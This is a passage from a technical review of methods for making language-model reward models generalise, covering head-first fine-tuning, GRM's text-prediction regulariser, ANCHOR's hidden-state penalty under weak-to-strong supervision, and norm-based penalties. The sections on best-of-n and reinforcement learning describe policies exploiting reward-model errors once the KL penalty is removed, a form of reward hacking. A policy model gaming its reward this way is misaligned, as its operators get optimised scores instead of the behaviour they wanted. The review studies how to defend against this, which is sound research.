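The effect varies widely between datasets. Training only the head did better on eight of the ten shifted datasets, but three of those eight, with gaps of 18 to 24 points, account for nearly all of the average difference. Fine-tuning did better on the other two, whose makers had copied the original collection procedure, and it led by 9.6 points on one of them. It also did better, by 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues deliberately started from a worse pretrained model.

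Overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning, and it still reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone.

They also measured how far features moved, and these results fit the theory less well. On one dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model features don't move at all in directions the training data doesn't cover. Either the unfamiliar pictures share most of their directions with the familiar ones, or the linear model explains only part of what goes wrong in a deep network.

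### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to fit the head on frozen features and then fine-tune the whole model. The head then needs to change less during fine-tuning, so the features change less too. In the animal dataset, features moved about a seventeenth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. The formal guarantee is weak because it covers only perfect pretrained features, where the first stage already fits the data and the second changes nothing.

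*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to language models and adds a second reason why the features change little. With a cross-entropy loss, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, the head's weights grow a lot during linear probing, which contributes to smaller feature changes during fine-tuning. The larger weights can also make the model overconfident, but dividing all outputs by a constant corrects this. A reward model trained this way would need that correction, because inflated scores weaken the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

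Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the head-first recipe on a text reward model. I expect it to protect the model's features less there than it does with images.

The recipe works when the first stage, which trains only the head, leaves little to correct. With images, the head alone came within about two points of full fine-tuning on familiar data. The difference is often larger with preferences, so the second stage would still have to change the features considerably.

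The nearest test comes from image generation, where *DualHeads* (2026) describes a generator that learns from a reward head while the head is still learning. Runs with an untrained head began far behind runs with a head trained in advance, but caught up about 8 hours into the 20-hour runs. The final rewards differed by less than 0.005, well within the noise. These results measure the generator, so they are only weak evidence of how the head would rank unfamiliar inputs.

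*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a simpler way to protect a trained reward model. Meta built a reward model for images by adding trainable vision layers to its text reward model, and found that freezing the text layers generally improved accuracy, especially on judgements that depended on knowledge or language quality. The text layers had already learned from preferences, so the result supports protecting useful features in general rather than pretrained features in particular.

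### Keeping the text-prediction head

Yang and colleagues started from Kumar and colleagues' theory and chose another remedy. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the output layer with which the backbone predicted text and puts the reward head beside it. Both heads read the same hidden states, and training minimises

(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text.

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, and L_text is a loss on the text-prediction head. The weight α is 0.01, or 0.001 if the reward head is linear. L_text would rise if the backbone discarded features used for text prediction. The features can still change as long as they stay useful for producing text, so this constrains them less than freezing would.

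Yang and colleagues tried three versions of L_text. Here, π(y) is the probability that the text-prediction head assigns to response y, and π₀(y) is the probability of y under the starting model.

| Version | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | −ln σ(β ln π(y⁺)) |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | −ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]) |
| DPO without a reference | −ln σ(β ln π(y⁺) − β ln π(y⁻)) |

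DPO, a common way to train a language model directly on comparisons, makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The version without π₀ saves the memory a second copy of the model would take up. The SFT version makes the chosen response more probable and ignores the rejected one. All three versions set β to 0.1.

In practice, the SFT formula is ordinary text prediction with a small weight. If a whole response has a log-probability of −100, for example, then β ln π(y⁺) is −10, and −ln σ(−10) is almost exactly 10, which equals −β ln π(y⁺). Multiplying by α gives the log-probability an effective weight of αβ = 0.001. Yang and colleagues also tried using the plain log-probability with a weight of 0.001. With 400,000 training pairs, this version scored within half a point of GRM on all three of their main tests.

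The combined loss has a derivation, though its last step is loose. Suppose an adversarial policy tries to get high scores from the reward model while paying a KL penalty. The best such policy has the form that Higuchi and colleagues start from, π* = π₀e^(r/β)/Z, with a constant Z for each prompt. Turned round, this gives

r = β ln(π*/π₀) + β ln Z.

Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels Z and gives the DPO loss. To get the SFT loss, we fix the average reward of the chosen responses at zero, which doesn't change how responses are ranked. The adversary's best payoff then equals −β times the average of ln[π*(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)], so the adversary gains less if its best policy favours the chosen responses.

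In this argument the reward determines π* completely. GRM replaces π* with a text-prediction head that only shares hidden states with the reward head, so the argument motivates the loss function but doesn't prove that GRM resists an adversary. Yang and colleagues also tried a variant closer to the derivation, which has no text-prediction head and directly pushes up the rewards of chosen responses. With 40,000 pairs, it changed accuracy by less than a point on each of the three tests. GRM's benefit therefore appears to depend on predicting text.

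### Accuracy with 8,000 to 400,000 comparisons

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and trained the backbone with LoRA. The comparisons came from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. The out-of-distribution tests were HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which records human judgements of chatbot answers. GRM in the table uses the SFT loss. The rows marked "web text" use a text-prediction loss on pretraining data (web pages, scientific papers and books) instead of on the chosen responses.

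| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 40,000 | GRM, web text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
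| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | GRM, web text | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

The 8,000-pair results are weak evidence that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features, which is how Yang and colleagues interpret them. Fine-tuning scores lower than freezing only on HHH-Alignment, by 3.7 points, and the two are level on MT-Bench. HHH-Alignment has 221 comparisons, so the difference amounts to about eight of them and could easily be chance. The frozen model also has a nonlinear head while the fine-tuned one has a linear head, and Kirin's results on frozen hidden states suggest that a nonlinear head can add a few points by itself.

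With 40,000 pairs or more, fine-tuning beats freezing on every test. The frozen model hardly improves with fifty times as much data, and its HHH-Alignment score falls slightly. So for a 2-billion-parameter backbone, the limits of the frozen features soon lower scores more than any distortion from fine-tuning does.

GRM's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is much better supported. It appears on all three tests at all three sizes, and it is larger out of distribution than in distribution once there are 40,000 pairs. GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beats the ordinary model trained on 400,000 on both out-of-distribution tests. This is reasonable evidence of distortion in the sense that fine-tuning loses something a better training method could keep, but there is little sign here of distortion in the sense that fine-tuning falls behind a frozen model.

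### Where GRM's advantage comes from

GRM's nonlinear reward head is not the main cause of its improvement. Out-of-distribution accuracy was lower when the regularisation weight was zero, which removes the text loss but keeps the new head. It was also lower at a weight of 0.1, so the text loss helps only in a fairly narrow range of weights. On RewardBench, a GRM with a linear head still did better than the linear baseline, scoring 69.5% against 64.5% when both used Gemma and 40,000 training pairs. Adding another layer to the head gave mixed results.

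The text loss may preserve old features, teach new ones, or both. The SFT loss trains the backbone on the chosen responses a second time, so GRM learns more from each pair and also forgets less. The web-text rows help separate the two effects, since web pages contain no information about which response people preferred. With 400,000 pairs, web text works as well as the chosen responses. With 40,000, it gives nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench and about half on HHH-Alignment. Preserving general features therefore seems to explain much of the improvement, and extra training on good responses may explain the rest when data are scarce. This division is rough, because the HHH-Alignment shortfall is again only about nine comparisons.

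The three text losses perform about equally with 400,000 pairs. With 40,000, SFT scores 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, DPO without a reference 76.6% and full DPO 71.6%. Full DPO, which learns from the same preference signal as the reward loss, adds the least. Learning to predict the text of responses appears to matter more than learning again which response won.

Any method that makes training less erratic might have produced some of the improvement. Averaging three ordinary reward models, with no text loss, produced about half of GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment and all of it on MT-Bench after 400,000 pairs. On RewardBench, with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 40,000 pairs, a linear GRM raised the average from 68.2% to 78.3%. About 60% of that gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident predictions, raised reasoning to 79.7%. It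 was a worse method overall because it lowered safety, but a large gain in reasoning evidently does not require preserved features.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't directly show how fine-tuning changed its features. A linear probe on the trained backbone gives more direct evidence. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested a related method that anchors hidden states to the pretrained model. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a probe was 4.9 points more accurate with the anchored states than with states from ordinary fine-tuning.

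The Gemma and Mistral results all used LoRA, which already limits how much the backbone can change. Yang and colleagues also trained every weight of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 700,000 comparisons. The resulting GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX, the ordinary reward model trained on the same data from the same starting model. Most of the gain was again in reasoning, where GRM scored 92.3% and FsfairX scored 86.4%.

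### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues then tested whether GRM resists over-optimisation. They reused Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, 20,000 labelled pairs and up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With Mistral-7B proxies, the gold score rose by about 1.5 under GRM and by about 0.5 under the ordinary reward model. Some other methods levelled off or declined once KL divergence passed 4, while GRM kept improving.

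The methods differed more in reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues ran PPO with no KL penalty, which leaves the policy free to exploit any error in the reward. The gold score soon began to fall under the ordinary reward models but rose under GRM. GPT-4o then compared the policies' final responses to 100 prompts. With Gemma reward models, it preferred the policy trained with GRM in 68 cases and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 27. With Mistral reward models, the split was 73 to 21.

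GRM also resisted over-optimisation when Yang and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of the training labels. Its gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards, whereas most of the other reward models were over-optimised more severely than with clean labels. Random flips are easier to average out than the consistent biases of human annotators, so real label errors could be more damaging.

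### Later tests by other groups

Two other groups have since trained GRM-style models as baselines for their own methods, with mixed results. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and two Llama backbones. The table gives accuracy (%), with category averages in the last two columns.

| Backbone | Training | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
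|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Frozen | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned with SFT loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuned | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Frozen | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuned with SFT loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

The 8-billion-parameter results resemble Kumar and colleagues' pattern on a smaller scale. Freezing lowers the score by 2.7 points in distribution and raises it by about a point out of distribution, while the SFT loss improves every score. But on the 3-billion-parameter model, both freezing and the SFT loss lower the scores on all three tests. Wang, Gan and colleagues conclude that the benefit of regularisation depends on the model.

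Kumar and colleagues' theory offers a possible reason, since pretrained features are worth protecting only if they are good, and the larger model probably has better ones. The Gemma-2B results only partly fit this explanation. Freezing also did worse on Gemma-2B with 400,000 pairs, but the text loss helped, even though Gemma-2B is smaller than either Llama model. Another possible explanation is that the regularisation weight happened to suit one Llama model and not the other.

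Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, report that GRM is very sensitive to that weight. They trained it on 40,000 pairs with weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Its RewardBench scores ranged from about 45% to 65%, below the ordinary reward model's score at every weight. Yang and colleagues had already found 0.1 too large, so poor results at the three higher weights are to be expected. But the result at 0.01, GRM's default, conflicts with the gain that Yang and colleagues report at that weight.

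The over-optimisation results replicate only in part. GRM may delay the decline in gold score, but it doesn't reliably prevent it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated Yang and colleagues' setting, GRM's gold score rose quickly and then fell under PPO, while under best-of-n it rose slowly and levelled off. When they trained Gemma reward models on a different preference dataset from the one that supplied the policy's prompts, GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n. With Mistral, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear over-optimisation.

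Like GRM, Zhang and colleagues' method adds a second head to the shared hidden states, but this head predicts human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. That task doesn't require the backbone to remain good at producing text. After training on 40,000 pairs, their model scored 72.9% on Unified-Feedback, 77.4% on HHH-Alignment and 73.0% on MT-Bench, about the same as the 71.5%, 78.7% and 73.0% that Yang and colleagues report for GRM. The comparison is uneven because the ratings are extra data. Still, a second task that makes the hidden states encode more than which response in each pair is preferred seems to help about as much as one that preserves text prediction, as GRM's does.

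## Holding hidden states close to the pretrained model

GRM protects pretrained features indirectly, by training the backbone to keep predicting text. ANCHOR, a May 2026 method and the source of the probe result in the previous section, directly penalises changes to the hidden states. It was tested on reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, where the reward model can also learn the weaker model's mistakes.

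### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this setup at OpenAI to imitate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, learns from correct labels and then labels new examples. A larger model, the student, trains on the teacher's labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could have learned. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

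PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy. On language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once, as it picked up the teacher's errors.

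In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues tried several ways of protecting the student's features, including training the head first, stronger weight decay and LoRA at various ranks. None improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but the test data resembled the training data, so there was less to gain from protecting general features. The best method for reward models was to fine-tune the student on the text of the comparisons, without labels, before training it on the teacher's preferences. This fits the GRM results, where predicting text also helped more than a second preference loss.

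### The penalty

ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and runs every training response through both models. If h₀(x,y) is the frozen copy's final-layer hidden state, the loss is

L_weak + λ · ‖h(x,y) − h₀(x,y)‖²,

where L_weak is the preference loss on the teacher's labels and the second term is an average over training responses. A larger λ holds the hidden states more tightly.

The preference loss pushes a chosen response's hidden state along the head's weights u, and the penalty pulls it back. If the hidden states could move freely and the teacher were certain of its label, the two forces would balance at

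h − h₀ = σ(−gap) · u / 2λ,

where gap is again the chosen score minus the rejected score. So the hidden state can still move in the direction that changes the score, but it moves less once the model ranks the pair correctly. Real hidden states share the backbone's weights and can't move independently, so this only describes the forces on them.

The penalty applies to hidden states on training text, where Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts they move most. Unlike GRM's text loss, it penalises all movements of the same length equally, including changes that would help on every dataset.

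The extra pass through the frozen copy added 14% to training time in one typical run. The finished reward model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

### Six datasets and two families of models

The teachers were Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B, and the students were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Three datasets covered helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three covered harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, the teacher trained on half of the training pairs and labelled the other half for the student. All training used LoRA.

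ANCHOR then tested each student on the dataset it was trained on and on the other two in the same category, which gives 12 in-distribution and 24 out-of-distribution results. No student trained on helpfulness was tested on harmlessness, or the reverse. Datasets in the same category still differ greatly. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labels also come from different sources, since several people graded each HelpSteer3 comparison while GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses.

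The developers report two main measures for a student trained on dataset S and tested on dataset T:

in-distribution gain = student's accuracy on S − teacher's accuracy on S

OOD gain = student's accuracy on T − teacher's accuracy on T.

Both lines use the same teacher, which was trained only on S. A third measure subtracts any in-distribution loss from the OOD gain, so a student can't score well by getting worse at the task it trained on. PGR is unsuitable here because its denominator can be close to zero. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen ceiling was only 0.08 points above the teacher, so ANCHOR's gain of 2.21 points became a PGR of about 2,700%.

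In these experiments, the teacher labels data like its own training data, and the shift comes at test time. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studied teachers that had to label unfamiliar data. The student ended up worse than its teacher with 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. The paper's remedy learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, so it deals with bad labels, which anchoring can't correct. In classification, it also keeps the student's backbone frozen.

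### Results

The largest improvement came from Llama trained on HelpSteer3. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Model trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama 8B, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama 8B, teacher's labels, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama 8B, correct labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

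On Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR raised the OOD gain from 1.46 to 8.19 points, which put the student level with a model trained on correct labels. It also made the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 better at choosing the best of four UltraFeedback responses, raising its accuracy from 45.2% to 48.9%.

This result is far from typical. Over all 24 transfers, ANCHOR improved accuracy by an average of 0.9 points and beat ordinary training in about three quarters of them. The average improvement was about 1.6 points for helpfulness and less than half a point for harmlessness. The four transfers from HelpSteer3 account for about half of the total improvement, and the developers had chosen λ using Llama on HelpSteer3. Many of the smaller differences could be noise. The reported standard deviations over three seeds can't confirm or rule this out, because dozens of them are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which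 is unlikely for real variation between runs.

Other methods did about as well on Anthropic Helpful without anchoring. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which partly trains the student on its own confident predictions instead of the teacher's labels, had an OOD gain of 8.06 points there and 7.64 on UltraFeedback. SEAM, another weak-to-strong method, gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful. But both did worse than the teacher on HelpSteer3, the confidence loss by 2.1 points and SEAM by 15.7. ANCHOR's advantage here is that it improves transfer without losing accuracy on familiar data. Its 8-point gain on Anthropic Helpful is weak evidence for preserved features, since a student can get the same gain without anchoring.

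### Whether training less would do the same

Anchoring makes the model change less, but methods that need less compute can do that too. The ANCHOR paper compares anchoring with four of them. The table shows each method's gain over the teacher, in points, for Llama trained on HelpSteer3.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | Mean OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (LoRA rank 16) | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 | 3.13 |
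| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 | 5.03 |
| LoRA rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 | 4.50 |
| 75% of the weight change | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 | 4.72 |
| 50% of the weight change | −17.20 | 3.73 | −10.01 | −3.14 |
| Weight penalty, 10⁻³ | 2.30 | 5.63 | 7.33 | 6.48 |
| Weight penalty, 10⁻⁴ | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 | 6.60 |
| Weight penalty, 10⁻⁵ | 2.26 | 6.16 | 7.58 | 6.87 |
| ANCHOR, λ = 10⁻² | 2.58 | 5.25 | 6.33 | 5.79 |
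| ANCHOR, λ = 10⁻³ | 2.69 | 7.10 | 6.69 | 6.90 |
| ANCHOR, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 | 8.06 |

Part of the benefit does come from training less. Early stopping alone gives nearly 40% of ANCHOR's improvement in mean OOD gain.

The weight penalty is a stronger competitor. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) calls it L2-SP and recommends it as a standard baseline. L2-SP penalises the squared distance of the weights from their pretrained values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. With a strength of 10⁻⁴, L2-SP gains 9.03 points on UltraFeedback, more than ANCHOR's 7.93, but only 4.16 on Anthropic Helpful. At its best, it achieves about three quarters of ANCHOR's mean OOD improvement over ordinary training, and ANCHOR at λ = 10⁻³ does no better than that.

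The case for anchoring hidden states instead of weights therefore rests on a lead of about 1.2 points at one value of λ. As the weight penalty weakens, its gain on Anthropic Helpful falls from 5.63 to 4.16, then rises to 6.16. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so differences of a point or two between settings may be noise.

Scaling down the weight change is weight interpolation. In the notation of *DaWin* (2024), the merged weights are (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁, where θ₀ is the pretrained model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned one and λ is the share of the change that remains. Image researchers use interpolation to improve the trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar data. They often start from a model such as CLIP, which can classify images before any fine-tuning, so θ₀ and θ₁ are both working classifiers. A pretrained language model, however, has no working reward head. With 50% of the change kept,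 the Llama reward model scored about 57% on HelpSteer3, and with 25% kept it scored 52%, hardly better than guessing. This is probably because the head no longer fits the features. Refitting the head after interpolation would make the test fairer.

With Qwen trained on HelpSteer3, training less doesn't explain any of ANCHOR's benefit on UltraFeedback. ANCHOR gained 4.69 points and the ordinary student gained 0.17, while early stopping lost 0.58 and LoRA at rank 8 lost 3.29. But on Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR was 2.61 points below the teacher, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary student, and tighter anchoring made the result worse. Even the Qwen student trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels did a point worse there than its much smaller teacher, so this transfer fails for some reason other than the teacher's errors.

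### Measuring how far the features moved

ANCHOR's developers used two measures, CKA and CCA, to compare each trained Llama model with the original. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe both. Run n texts through two models and put the hidden states in the rows of matrices X and Y, with each column shifted to average zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

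‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This compares which texts are similar to which in each model. It equals 1 if the two models agree on all the dot products between texts, up to one overall scale, and 0 if no feature in one model correlates with any feature in the other.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead finds the pair of weighted sums, one of each model's features, that correlate most strongly. It then finds more such pairs, using only sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

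The two-feature example from the start of the report shows how CCA and CKA differ. If quality and length are uncorrelated and equally variable, tripling the quality feature lowers CKA to 0.78 but leaves CCA at exactly 1, because CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation. That tripling decided whether a newly trained head ranked the test pair correctly, so CCA can miss changes that matter for learning. CKA misses fewer changes, but it still ignores rotations. ANCHOR penalises rotations because they move each hidden state away from its starting point.

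CCA also needs a lot of text. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores invertible linear transformations gives the same result for all representations with at least as many independent features as there are examples. HelpSteer3's test set has 1,830 responses and the Llama hidden state has 4,096 entries, so CCA on one full hidden state per response would be uninformative. It would need fewer dimensions or more vectors per response.

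By both measures, the hidden states moved furthest from the original Llama's in the middle and final layers. ANCHOR generally reduced this movement, which is expected in the final layer because the penalty acts there. Setting λ to 10⁻² kept the hidden states closest to the original, but 10⁻⁴ gave equal or higher accuracy in all nine comparisons across three pairs of model and training dataset. Since 10⁻⁴ was the lowest value tested, the best value may be lower.

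*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off in networks that model atoms and molecules. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the representations of unfamiliar inputs by 6.54, while multi-task fine-tuning moved them by 1.97 and generalised better. Freezing the backbone removed all drift but gave poor results on familiar data. Ordinary fine-tuning also moved the representations of unfamiliar inputs much further than those of familiar ones, whereas Kumar and colleagues' linear model predicts the opposite. Small drift on the training text therefore does not guarantee small drift elsewhere.

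### Whether the backbone or the head improved

CKA and CCA don't measure whether the features became better for judging responses. The ANCHOR paper tested this by freezing the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitting the same kind of linear probe to each, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. The table gives the probes' accuracy (%).

| Backbone | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
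|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.07 | 55.06 | 69.33 |
| Confidence loss | 70.19 | 58.96 | 70.05 |
| ANCHOR | 75.19 | 59.95 | 70.25 |

When both models get a new head trained in the same way, ANCHOR's gains over ordinary training are 4.12, 4.89 and 0.92 points, the last on UltraFeedback. With the original heads, the gains are 6.73 points on Anthropic Helpful and 3.13 on UltraFeedback. Most of the improvement on Anthropic Helpful therefore remains with the new heads, which suggests that it comes from the backbone. On UltraFeedback, less than a third remains, so much of that improvement may depend on how well the original head fitted the features.

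Giving only the head correct labels raised the ordinary model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful slightly, from 54.4% to 55.1%. This is some of the more direct evidence that a reward model can fail on new text because of its fine-tuned features. The split between backbone and head is only approximate, because the probes were less accurate on HelpSteer3 than the models' own heads and so did not extract all the useful information.

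The probes don't show that ANCHOR preserved pretrained information, because the comparison doesn't include a probe on the original Llama. The anchored backbone might have kept features that Llama already had, or it might have learned better ones from the same labels. The confidence loss, which has no anchor, also produced most of the improvement on Anthropic Helpful.

### The gap that remains with correct labels

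Most of the performance lost on unfamiliar data comes from training on a different dataset, not from the weak teacher. The ANCHOR paper compares each student with a model of the same size trained on correct labels from the test dataset, and splits the difference into two parts. The first is what a model loses by training on correct labels from the wrong dataset, and the second is what it loses by using the teacher's labels instead of correct ones.

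Training on a different dataset from the target lost 5.22 points on average. Using the teacher's labels instead of correct ones lost another 1.15 points for ordinary students and 0.23 for anchored ones. Llama's transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful was much harder than average. Training on Anthropic Helpful itself gave 72.6% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for correct HelpSteer3 labels and 54.4% for the teacher's labels. ANCHOR recovered all 6.6 points lost to weak labels, but hardly any of the 11.7 lost to the change of dataset.

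This split leaves open whether anchoring can reduce the larger part, because the models trained on correct labels had no anchor. Theory gives some reason to expect that it could. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a two-layer reward model with a separate group of neurons for each task. When the model trains on correct rewards for one task, with inputs spread evenly in all directions, it forgets other tasks whose features point in similar directions. Training on a weak teacher's outputs can preserve those features, but only under special conditions, such as inputs that nearly all lie in the target task's own subspace. The damage in this model depends on the inputs and the overlap between tasks, so correct labels don't prevent it.

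The preference datasets also differ in several ways, including their prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so ANCHOR doesn't claim that drift is the only cause of poor transfer. For example, if two groups of annotators have different preferences, a reward model that learns perfectly from one group will still disagree with the other, however well it keeps its pretrained features.

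## How the size of hidden states affects over-optimisation

ANCHOR limits how far hidden states move during training, whereas Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) study the length of hidden states in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They argue that Bradley-Terry training makes these lengths, or norms, vary too much between responses, and that this is the main source of over-optimisation. They use "over-optimisation" in an unusual sense, to mean that a reward model keeps improving on text like its training data while it stagnates or gets worse on other text, even if no policy is involved.

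### How length can stand in for direction

A linear head's score is a dot product, so it has three factors:

r = |u| · |h| · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the head's weights u and the hidden state h. Suppose a model already ranks a training pair correctly, with a score gap of 2. Doubling the length of both hidden states doubles the gap to 4 and lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, although neither direction has changed. The same doubling turns a gap of −1 on an unfamiliar pair into −2, so the model gives the better response a 12% chance of winning instead of 27%. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) describes this effect in classifiers, where training keeps enlarging the outputs on examples the classifier already gets right.

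Doubling the length of every hidden state makes the model more confident without changing its rankings, but uneven lengths can change which response ranks higher. For example, if the head has length 1 and the hidden states for responses A and B both have length 100, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.04, A scores 5 and B scores 4. If B's hidden state grows to length 130 and keeps its direction, B scores 5.2 and ranks above A. This is why Hong and colleagues focus on the spread of the hidden states' lengths, or norms.

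They rule out the head as the source of the growing score gaps because its norm, |u|, stayed within about 2% of 1, its expected starting value. But the distance between the chosen and rejected hidden states and the spread of those distances both grew throughout training.

However, the head probably stayed within a few percent of its random starting point, so nearly all the learning happened in the backbone. The 3-billion-parameter models trained for 400 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.000003. With an Adam-type optimiser, the usual choice, each weight could move by only about 0.0006, while a typical starting weight in the Llama head is 0.018.

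### A penalty on the average score

Hong and colleagues' remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). For a batch of |B| pairs, which contains 2|B| responses, the loss is

L = L_reward + λ · m², where m = (1/2|B|) · (sum of all scores in the batch).

The penalty is zero when the scores average zero. Hong and colleagues argue that, because |u| is close to 1, a score can be extreme only if the hidden state has a large component along u. Penalising extreme scores should therefore keep hidden states from growing too long.

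The formula doesn't quite do this. Its gradient pushes every hidden state in the batch by the same amount, (m/|B|) · u, regardless of the response's score. The paper gives the gradient as (r/|B|) · u, where r is that score. That gradient would come from penalising the average squared score, which does restrain extreme scores. The experiments probably used the formula's weaker penalty, since the method's name and description match it.

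Eisenstein and colleagues earlier used a similar penalty to make scores comparable across the reward models in their ensembles. Without it, the models' scores could differ by a constant for each prompt, so their median or minimum would not be meaningful. Their penalty is the average of (r⁺ + r⁻)², which centres every pair separately. The table shows all three penalties on a batch of two pairs.

| Scores of the two pairs | Squared batch mean (BSR's formula) | Squared pair sum (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Average squared score (BSR's stated gradient) |
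|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8) and (10, 8) | 81 | 324 | 82 |
| (10, 8) and (−8, −10) | 0 | 324 | 82 |
| (10, −10) and (10, −10) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Only the last penalty directly discourages the wide gaps in the bottom row. The other two shift both scores in a pair equally, so they can narrow the gap only indirectly, through the backbone's shared weights.

Hong and colleagues don't include the pairwise penalty among the losses they compare in their main tests, although it is easy to use. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's popular library for training language models lists it as an option that is off by default.

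### Four tests with seen and unseen text

The main experiment separates new prompts from new sources of responses. It uses UltraFeedback, in which 17 language models answered the prompts and each prompt has four responses. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 heads, played the gold judge. Hong and colleagues took 51,200 prompts and trained on two of the four responses to each. They then built four test sets:

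- **Both seen:** the other two responses to the training prompts.
- **New prompts:** held-out prompts, answered by the same 17 models.
- **New sources:** the training prompts, answered by Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-7B.
- **Both new:** the held-out prompts, answered by those four models.

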